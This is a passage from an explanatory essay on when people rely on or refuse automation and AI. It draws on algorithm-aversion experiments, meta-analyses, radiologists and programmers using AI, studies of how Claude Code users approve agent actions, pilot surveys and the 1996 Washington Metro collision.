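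A researcher also needs to know how people perform without the AI's suggestion. A person who accepts a wrong figure may have trusted the AI, or may have misread the table and would have written the same figure anyway. Skitka could attribute most of the missed events in the flight task to the aid because students without it missed almost none of those events.

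## Why do operators refuse automation that outperforms them?

Operators who turn down a better machine have often misjudged the machine or themselves. But many still refuse after seeing the machine's score and their own, and the evidence suggests that they care more about producing the result themselves than about avoiding machines. Some refusals are sensible, most clearly those involving alarms.

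### Alarms that are usually false

As the opening section showed, most of an accurate alarm's warnings can be false when the danger is rare. Suppose an alarm sounds for 99 per cent of dangerous cases and 1 per cent of normal ones, and one case in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 cases, it will sound for 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 999 of the 99,900 normal ones, so only about 9 per cent of its warnings will be true.

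This alarm is right in 99 per cent of cases, but an operator who always assumed that nothing was wrong would be right in 99.9 per cent. The alarm is useful only because a missed event is usually much worse than a needless response. When 9 per cent of alarms are true, responding is worthwhile if a missed event does more than about 11 times as much harm as a response. Suppose responding means stopping a production line for ten minutes. The operator should ignore the alarm if a missed fault would stop the line for an hour, but respond every time if it would stop the line for three hours, even though about ten in every eleven responses will be needless.

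Researchers call it the "cry wolf" effect when people ignore an alarm because it has been false before. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Bliss and others, who reduced the effect by publicising how trustworthy the alarm was. This suggests that some people had underrated the alarm. Experience can easily lead them to do so. In the example, an operator's first ten alarms have a 39 per cent chance of all being false. An operator who then concluded that the alarm was useless would be making an appraisal error, and learning how trustworthy the alarm was could correct it. This information should make no difference to an operator who already knew it and had rightly decided not to respond.

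Designers can prevent much of this problem by avoiding the badly set thresholds that Parasuraman and Riley criticise. If they raised this alarm's threshold until it sounded in only 0.1 per cent of normal cases, the alarm would still catch about 94 per cent of dangerous events, assuming the normal distributions of signal detection theory. Almost half its alarms would then be true. The stricter alarm would miss five more events in every 100,000 cases than the original, but it would be much safer if operators responded to it and ignored the original.

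### Overrating one's own work

Operators may refuse automation that outperforms them because they think too highly of their own work. Dzindolet and colleagues expected this because people overrate themselves in many other settings. For example, people exaggerate their contribution to a group's work, overestimate how many tasks they can finish in a given time and are overconfident in negotiations.

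The reasons students wrote down offer some support. In one of the 1999 soldier-detection experiments, 23 per cent of participants wrote that they relied on themselves because they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves. However, they wrote this after choosing, so they may have been looking for a respectable way to defend a choice they had made for some other reason.

The feedback experiments described earlier give stronger evidence. Showing people the scores reduced refusals but did not end them, so people probably refuse automation partly because they overrate themselves, but not only for that reason.

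### Expecting a machine to be nearly perfect

People may also refuse a machine because it falls short of their expectations. Before they started work, students expected the detector to make only about 14 errors in 200 trials. Dzindolet and colleagues call these high expectations a "bias towards automation" and note that they conflict with earlier reports that people start with a low opinion of machines.

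High expectations can make errors more noticeable. Pfister, Weller and Kunde (2020) cite research on automation bias as showing that people expect machines to be more predictable than other people, and so detect and remember a machine's malfunctions better than a person's errors. A student who expected the detector to make 14 errors and noticed 20 might feel let down by it, even if the student had made 40 and the detector was still the better choice.

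The best-known evidence that people judge machines harshly comes from forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm, a fixed procedure for turning data into a prediction. People often chose the human, a tendency the researchers named algorithm aversion. Participants were especially averse to the algorithm after seeing it perform, even if they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

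It can be rational to lose confidence in a machine more quickly than in a person, because one error can reveal more about the machine. Suppose that 95 machines in 100 are sound and err in 1 per cent of cases, while the other five are faulty and err in half of cases. An operator should expect a new machine to err about 3.5 per cent of the time. If it gets its first case wrong, the chance that it is faulty rises from 5 to 72 per cent, and the operator should now expect it to err about 37 per cent of the time. If the operator already knows that a colleague errs in 20 per cent of cases, the same mistake by the colleague shouldn't change that estimate.

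This defence doesn't apply to an operator who has seen a longer record. If the machine gets the next ten cases right, the chance that it is faulty falls below 1 per cent, and the operator should trust it again. A statistical forecast also differs from a machine that breaks down, because even a sound formula will make errors when the future is uncertain. People who watched the algorithm beat a human forecaster and then chose the human therefore probably gave the algorithm's errors too much weight.

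### Wanting some control over the result

Some operators may prefer manual control because they like to influence the result. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that students relied on themselves to gain an illusion of control, but these students had nothing to lose by doing so.

Experiments that let people change a machine's answers test the idea more directly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; journal version 2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report three studies in which people earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. They conclude that people will use imperfect algorithms "if they can (even slightly) modify them".

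In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a different task. Their 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, using the time, the type of day and the weather. Demand averaged 190 bikes an hour. The researchers told everyone that a model using the same information was off by 80 bikes on average, and offered a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy.

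Before making any of their 20 predictions, participants in two of the groups had to choose whether to use the model. One of these groups could not change the model's predictions, and the other could change each one by up to 50 bikes. The researchers did not ask a third group to choose, because its members saw all of the model's predictions and could change them as much as they liked.

| | Could not change the model's predictions | Could change them by up to 50 bikes | Could change them freely |
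|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to use the model | 51.1% | 73.9% | No choice required |
| Average error, including people who refused the model | 128 bikes | 110 bikes | 100 bikes |

Letting participants make small changes thus raised the share who used the model by almost 23 percentage points. The researchers also showed about half the participants graphs of how the model used each piece of information. Of those who had to choose, 63.9 per cent used the model if they had seen the graphs and 60.2 per cent if they hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

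Refusing the model greatly increased people's errors. If the model's error on these predictions was about 80 bikes, the people who refused it when they couldn't change it must have had an average error of about 180. They knew how accurate the model was but had no record of their own accuracy, so many of them probably overrated themselves.

The extra users may have wanted control for its own sake, or they may have thought they could correct the model's mistakes. The second belief had some basis, since 68 participants did better than the model and 67 of them had access to its predictions. But people who could change the predictions freely had an average error of 100, so on average they would have done better not to change them. Limiting changes to 50 bikes seems to have prevented most of this harm. If the people in that group who refused the model also had an average error of about 180, those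 who used it averaged about 85.

A rational person should like an adjustable model at least as much as a fixed one, since they can always leave its predictions unchanged. So the greater use of the adjustable model doesn't show that people value control over accuracy. An experimenter could test for that by showing participants how much their own changes had helped or harmed earlier predictions, then offering them a choice between a fixed model and a slightly less accurate adjustable one.

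### Earning the reward and beating the machine

Some students felt they ought to earn their coupons themselves. One wrote that "anything earned should be based on how well I did or didn't do." Students gave such moral reasons less often when their aid was a machine than when they believed it was another participant, so people seem less uneasy about profiting from a machine's work. A sense of obligation can therefore explain why some students relied on themselves, but not why anyone would be especially reluctant to use a machine.

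An operator may also refuse automation because they see the machine as a rival. Researchers call this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill, won and died from the effort. Beck and colleagues tested for it in 2009 by telling operators how many errors they and an automated device had made in finding targets. "Self-reliant" operators then chose between their own performance and the device's, while "other-reliant" operators, who had less personal stake in the human option, chose between another person's performance and the device's.

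Self-reliance increased disuse and decreased misuse, so operators chose the human option more often whether it was better or worse. If having a personal stake had only made them think harder about the scores, both kinds of error should have fallen. The pattern is good evidence that people give their own performance more weight than the scores justify, and that at least some refusals are not appraisal errors.

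This finding is weaker evidence of rivalry in particular. An operator who relies on their own performance might want to beat the device, earn the reward fairly or keep control of the outcome, and all three motives disappear when the alternative is another person's performance. An experimenter could isolate rivalry by giving everyone the same choice but describing the device to some as an opponent and to others as a tool they had helped to set up. If rivalry matters, more of those told it was an opponent should refuse it.

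### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments have found the opposite of algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) called it algorithm appreciation when people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's. MIT's *How we really judge AI* contrasts their finding that people preferred AI advice to human advice with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a human's. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* adds that participants in Logg and colleagues' study gave algorithmic advice substantial weight, particularly when they were not experts in the subject.

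*Who's Sense is This?* (2026) suggests that people avoid algorithms when a bad decision could do harm, as in university admissions, and welcome them when little depends on the answer, as in predicting which songs will be popular. The comparison behind this claim is weak evidence, because it involves only two papers, which also differed in other ways. Dietvorst and colleagues found that aversion was strongest after people had seen the algorithm perform, which could explain the difference in the two papers' results even if the stakes were equal.

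People's preferences may also depend on which comparison they are asked to make. Someone can prefer an algorithm's answer to a stranger's and still prefer their own to both, as the students in the soldier experiments seem to have done. This can't explain all the evidence, because *Who's Sense is This?* reports that people sometimes prefer an algorithm's judgement even to their own.

People can also prefer AI advice to advice from other people when they judge AI-written text. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students estimated how much of a news article a human had written. GPT-2, an early language model, had written the rest. Students relied more on advice from ChatGPT, running GPT-4, or from linguistic experts than on advice from other students. They may simply have been looking for the most knowledgeable adviser, which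 would be a sensible reason to choose either ChatGPT or the experts.

People who are reluctant to follow AI advice may be cautious about it rather than rejecting it outright. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* describes two experiments in which people took longer to evaluate advice from an AI than from a human. In the second, they also agreed with the AI less often on difficult cases. The researchers fitted evidence accumulation models, which assume that a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decides. In these models, people needed more evidence before either agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, so the researchers attributed the reluctance to caution. The extra time is useful if it helps people find errors, but it is wasted if the AI is as reliable as the human and the evidence is equally clear.

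### What the combined evidence shows

Several recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have tried to explain when people prefer AI. They measure this preference with Cohen's d, the difference between people's average responses to AI and to humans, divided by the standard deviation. A positive d means that people preferred AI.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual. Otherwise, they preferred humans (d = −0.50). If responses are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person's response to AI would be more favourable than another person's response to a human about 58 per cent of the time in the first case and 36 per cent in the second.

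People seem to prefer AI only when it is capable and the decision does not seem to need tailoring. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports that, with eight outliers removed, the average result was −0.43 for capable AI in decisions that seemed to need tailoring, and −0.47 for less capable AI in decisions that did not. Negative values mean a preference for humans. Results also varied widely. Even when both conditions held, the researchers expected 80 per cent of new results to lie between −0.14 and 0.67, which includes a mild preference for humans.

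Finding a camouflaged soldier probably meets both conditions, because students expected the detector to outperform a person and the answer doesn't need to be tailored to the individual. The meta-analysis therefore implies that they would prefer the detector to another person. Their refusal to choose it over themselves fits better with a preference for their own work than with a general aversion to machines.

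Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, analysed 287 effects from more than 119,000 people and found a small average preference for humans over AI (d = −0.15). With other features of the AI, the task and the study held constant, acceptance was 0.475 higher when people saw the AI as more capable than humans, but not clearly higher when the AI was merely described as reliable or as making few errors. A rational operator would respond this way, because a machine's reliability matters only in comparison with the alternative. However, only 21 of the 287 effects involved AI that people saw as more capable.

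Acceptance was also 0.335 lower when the AI carried out actions instead of giving advice. People may value control, but an AI that acts alone can also do more damage before anyone intervenes. Acceptance was 0.36 higher when participants could earn extra money for doing well, so people may indulge a preference for humans less when it costs them money. These comparisons are between different experiments, and those that offered extra money may have differed from the rest in ways that the analysis didn't include.

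The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, which found that people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they only judged its content. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt remote or personally unimportant. An opinion survey could therefore show that people think well of an AI but be a poor guide to whether they would use it.

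### Does the aversion persist with current AI?

Aversion to AI seems to be declining. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 effects from two decades of experiments with 76,142 people. The average effect was −0.21, with negative values indicating aversion, but it approached zero in the most recent years. The change was clearest in people's judgements of how well AI performs. Effects were also smaller in more realistic studies, which suggests that artificial experiments have exaggerated the aversion.

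Li and colleagues found a slower change in the same direction. Adjusted for other differences, acceptance rose by about 0.02 a year. At that rate, it would take seven or eight years to remove an average aversion of 0.15.

The meta-analyses disagree about robots. *Not all AI is created equal* found the most negative responses to AI with a physical body, while *AI aversion or appreciation?* found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. The samples covered different kinds of studies, so it would be unwise to apply either result to every robot.

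These analyses provide little evidence about the newest systems. All the articles listed in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot based on a large language model. The other two analyses appeared in 2025, so they can't include experiments with AI systems released in 2026. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviewed economic experiments published from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that neither aversion nor appreciation adequately describes how people respond to AI. People sometimes underused helpful AI because they couldn't see how it worked, wanted to keep their autonomy or distrusted the institution behind it. They also sometimes relied too much on poor systems, or handed decisions to AI to shift responsibility.

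Operators might still refuse better machines even if aversion to AI disappeared. The meta-analyses mostly compare responses to AI with responses to another human, so they don't measure how often people reject AI in favour of their own work. An average preference for humans also doesn't measure disuse, because the human may sometimes be the better choice. Researchers could repeat the coupon experiment with a current AI system to find out whether operators still refuse automation that outperforms them.

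## Do people at work decide better than people in experiments?

In the few studies that have tested professionals, they too misjudged how much automation helped, even though they know their work far better than students know a laboratory task. Most participants in the experiments described so far were students who had never done the task and worked at it for an hour or two. A radiologist, by contrast, has read thousands of X-rays, can harm a patient by misreading one, and may use the same software for years.

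Experience helps people choose well only if they find out how well they and the software have performed. Some of the students in the soldier experiments saw their own score and the software's after 200 slides. Radiologists seldom get such scores, because most chest disorders have no definitive test that would show whether the radiologist or the software was right.

### Radiologists with a second opinion from AI

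In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 professional radiologists in an experiment. Its first results appeared in 2023. The radiologists examined chest X-rays from a pool of 324 hospital patients, estimated the probability that each disorder was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used.

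Most of the radiologists saw each patient once, but 68 judged the same patients with and without the AI. Of these, 33 waited at least two weeks between readings, so that they would be unlikely to remember their earlier answers.

The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their estimates were 18 per cent closer to the AI's but no more accurate on average. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

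On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a disorder a very low probability, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. It also improved the accuracy of those who had been unsure and reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. A radiologist who used the predictions correctly would not have become less accurate by seeing them, because they could have ignored any that were uninformative.

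### Underweighting advice and counting evidence twice

To explain these results, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to the AI and to their own reading. In the model that fitted best:

log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(weight of the AI's prediction) + 0.88 × log(own odds)

"Weight" means the same here as it did for an aid's verdict. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, both multipliers should be 1. By that standard, the radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the influence it deserved. Students similarly shift their cutoffs too little after an aid's verdict.

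Giving the AI too little weight can't explain why it sometimes made radiologists' decisions worse. Someone who adjusts in the right direction but not far enough will still decide at least as well as they would have alone. The researchers therefore propose a further error, signal dependence neglect. The radiologists behaved as if all of the AI's output were new evidence, although they had already counted part of that evidence when they looked at the same X-ray.

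Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a disorder. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40 per cent, and the AI then reports 30 per cent. Compared with the 10 per cent base rate, the AI's figure is evidence for the disorder, with a weight of about 3.9. A radiologist who followed the formula would raise their estimate from 40 to about 50 per cent. If the AI had independent evidence, that change would be too small, because the correct estimate would be 72 per cent. But if the AI based its figure on the same shadow, its report adds nothing, and the radiologist should stay at 40 per cent. They might even lower their estimate, because the AI's estimate from that shadow was lower than theirs.

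When the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 per cent, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although the best use of the same information would have lowered them.

Radiologists seem to give the AI's advice too little weight, even allowing for its overlap with what they already know. The researchers also fitted two versions of the model that counted only the AI's new information, for which the correct multiplier is 1 whatever the overlap. The radiologists' multiplier was 0.25 in one version and 0.53 in the other, although both versions fitted the data less well.

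### Would real patients have made a difference?

The radiologists were reading old cases, so their mistakes could not hurt anyone, but two comparisons suggest that they took the work seriously. Some of them could win a $120 bonus for accurate estimates, and the AI affected them in much the same way as the others. The participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients in hospital. Their accuracy shows that they read the X-rays with normal care, but they might still treat an AI's advice differently if they could be sued for ignoring it.

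About 60 per cent of the radiologists had used AI for radiology before, and most were not hostile to the AI in the study. Before starting, they all saw figures on its accuracy, a comparison with other radiologists and 50 example cases. In a survey at the end, only 16 per cent thought the AI was inaccurate.

About 48 per cent of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. People who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more. If that result holds up, knowing when one is likely to be wrong matters more for using an aid than years of practice.

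These errors concern judgement rather than motive. The researchers leave open whether radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a false idea of what the AI's predictions meant, which would be an appraisal error. They did not test for intent errors, because radiologists never had to choose between their own score and the AI's. They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to the radiologist alone or the AI alone than to have the radiologist combine the two judgements.

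### Programmers who thought they were faster

Programmers decide many times a day whether to write code themselves or ask an AI for it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two trials with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. In the early 2025 trial, 16 programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

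The programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (95 per cent confidence interval: 2 to 39 per cent). They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20 per cent.

The programmers did not have to use the AI even on tasks where it was allowed, so a programmer who realised that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. Their estimates show that they had misjudged which option was faster, and they kept using the AI because of this appraisal error.

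This error is easy to make because a programmer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never learns how long it would have taken the other way. Waiting for an AI may also feel shorter than struggling with the code, or take less effort. If so, some programmers may have been right to use it even though it took longer, but they would still have been wrong about the time.

### A better tool and a spoiled comparison

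In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with 57 programmers, including 10 from the earlier one. By then, many programmers had started to use agents, AI systems that can edit files and run commands by themselves.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
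| New programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later estimates are compatible with no effect, and METR considers them unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

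Selection of this kind can hide a large benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would cut five of them to two hours each and make no difference to the rest, reducing the total from 100 hours to 60. If the programmer submits only the five tasks that AI can't speed up, the trial will show no benefit. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR therefore thinks the true benefit was probably larger than the estimates, and that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026.

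The refusals are weaker evidence of a benefit than they seem, because programmers in the earlier trial, in early 2025, were also sure that AI was saving them time, and they were wrong. A year later the tools may have improved enough to make that belief true, even if programmers had become no better at judging them.

Time per task has also become a poorer measure of whether using AI is the right choice. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent ran. An agent that takes 90 minutes but needs only 20 minutes of the programmer's attention may be a better choice than an hour of manual work. Others told the researchers that code quality, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed when they used AI. An investigator would have to put a value on all of these differences before calling the choice a mistake.

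### How users of AI agents change their checking

People have to decide both whether to use an AI agent and how closely to supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users had to approve each action before the agent took it, but they could choose to approve all actions automatically.

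People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work that follows one instruction) compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervised the agent, but had moved from approving each step to stepping in when something went wrong.

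That change would be sensible if most actions were harmless and users could undo the harmful ones. But the increase in interruptions does not prove that users were watching carefully, because users who approve everything in advance have to interrupt the agent to stop it, whereas those who approve each action can refuse the next one. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These reasons don't show how many harmful actions users let through.

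The comparison is also partly between different people. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much experience itself changed them.

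Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Users who knew more about the task gave the agent more to do. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. Sessions ended in verified success 28 to 33 per cent of the time for users of intermediate skill or above, compared with 15 per cent for novices.

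Experts did not hand over less, as they should have if skill mainly made people confident in their own work. They may have been better at giving precise instructions and spotting errors, which makes the agent more useful to them. However, the company used Claude to rate each user's expertise from the record of the session, so a session that went smoothly could have made its user look more expert. The study also can't show how well the same people would have done without the agent.

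### Approving almost everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission to act, and the company suggests that many were clicking without reading. But they rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9 per cent. Rejections don't necessarily show careful checking either, because users may reject a plan when they want something else. Judging how well people check requests requires knowing which ones were dangerous.

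The company arranged this in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous request during a programming session. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the request came early in the session, and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more others.

Some decline is reasonable, because a person who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to think the next one is probably harmless too. But even a small chance that a command could destroy valuable data justifies the few seconds it takes to read it. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people at work may do better. The company was also using the results to support adding an automatic check to its product, which would replace most requests for approval.

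Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of the company's plans have used this automatic check by default. The earlier figures on manual approval therefore describe choices that many users no longer face. A future rise in automatic approval could come entirely from the new default rather than from greater trust in the agent.

### When pilots take over

Recent studies of pilots provide better evidence of their opinions than of their choices. For *Investigating Young Pilots' Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation*, Bender, Hayden and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven trainee pilots and four flight instructors. The instructors taught students to use automation only in straight and level flight, and not to rely on it in bad weather or at critical moments. They also taught students to fly the aircraft first, then navigate, then communicate, and only then automate. Even so, they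 thought a student's comfort with automation influenced whether the student used it, and complained that some students relied on it too much.

Six of the seven trainees said they would disconnect the automation and fly by hand if they had trouble with it. This is often a good rule. A pilot who can't tell what an autopilot is doing has reason to expect it to perform worse than usual, and reprogramming it takes attention away from flying. But trainees also reported feeling overwhelmed when they had to program the automation, talk to air traffic control and fly at the same time. Disconnecting it then would spare them the programming but give them more flying to do by hand. Interviews with seven people can't show how often they follow this rule in the air, or whether they fly better when they do.

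Miller, Holley and colleagues (2025), in *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck*, surveyed 220 pilots, 40 per cent of whom had flown more than 10,000 hours. About 73 per cent believed that AI could make accurate and timely decisions, but only 52 per cent trusted it to assist with pilots' tasks, so some pilots seem to want more from AI than accuracy. The survey can't show whether these pilots would turn down a system that flew better than they did. Their trust in AI may not predict whether they would use it, since trust did not predict use among the Army aviators described earlier.

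### Why workplace records seldom reveal the kind of error

To tell an appraisal error from an intent error, a researcher needs to know which option was better, which option the operator believed was better overall, and whether the operator was free to choose. Workplace records rarely contain all of this. The Claude Code logs record what users did, but not what they thought would happen if they acted differently. The interviews with pilots record beliefs but don't measure performance.

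The early-2025 programming trial came closest, because it measured both the programmers' beliefs and the effect of allowing AI. Many programmers misjudged that effect, and the trial found no sign that people knowingly chose the slower option. But it could hardly have found any, since programmers who think AI makes them faster can't commit an intent error by using it to save time.

An employer could run a better test by asking programmers to estimate how long each task would take with and without AI, then randomly assigning some tasks to be done each way to measure the real difference. After seeing the results, the programmers would choose whether to use AI on the remaining tasks, and say which option they expected to be faster and why they chose it or the alternative. Programmers who kept using AI for a kind of task where they accepted it was slower would be making an intent error if they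 wanted only to save time, but not if they used it because it was less tiring.

### When the employer makes the choice

Operators can follow a machine simply because their employer leaves them no alternative. This happened on the Washington Metro on the night of 6 January 1996, as heavy snow approached the city. The account here comes from the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996).

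All trains were running automatically, with a computer controlling acceleration, speed and braking. The train operators were on board mainly to monitor the system. In November 1995, the superintendent of the control centre had told controllers to let operators switch to manual driving only in an emergency. In bad weather, controllers were to change the settings that limited a train's acceleration and top speed.

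After ten o'clock, the control centre began to hear that trains were sliding past station platforms on slippery track. One of the two Red Line controllers said he had asked the superintendent several times to let operators drive manually, and that the superintendent had refused each time. At about 10.40, a four-car train failed to stop at Shady Grove, the last station on the line. It ran about 470 feet beyond the platform and hit an empty train standing on the track. The operator died, and the two passengers were unhurt.

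The NTSB blamed the transit authority's management and board for making automatic driving the standard in all weather without fully understanding how the control system and the trains' brakes worked together. It also blamed them for not letting staff use their own knowledge and judgement in decisions about safety. Management had also given only spoken instructions against leaving a spare train on the track used by arriving trains, although it knew this was dangerous. This failing was unrelated to the choice between manual and automatic driving. In a letter about the accident, the NTSB concluded that there would have been no collision if the spare train had been on the other track.

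By the controller's account, he had noticed the problem that night and wanted to change modes, so he made neither an appraisal error nor an intent error. The managers had made the choice, which makes this a case of what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse. Someone who looked only at how the trains ran would see complete dependence on automation and might infer that the staff trusted it too much.

Managers who consider only averages may ban manual control even when allowing it in some conditions would reduce errors. Suppose a railway makes 100,000 station stops, 2,000 of them in snow. Automatic control overruns the platform once in 10,000 dry stops but once in 100 snowy ones, while human drivers overrun once in 2,000 stops in any weather. Automatic driving at every stop would cause about 30 overruns and manual driving 50, so a manager might ban manual driving. Letting drivers take over only in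 snow would reduce the total to about 11.

Letting staff choose helps only if they choose well. If the drivers in this example also took over for half the dry stops, overruns would rise to about 30 again, and the ban would work just as well. An employer who knows that staff often misjudge the machine may therefore be right to limit their choice. At Shady Grove, however, the reports of trains overrunning platforms gave managers a specific reason to reconsider the rule that night.
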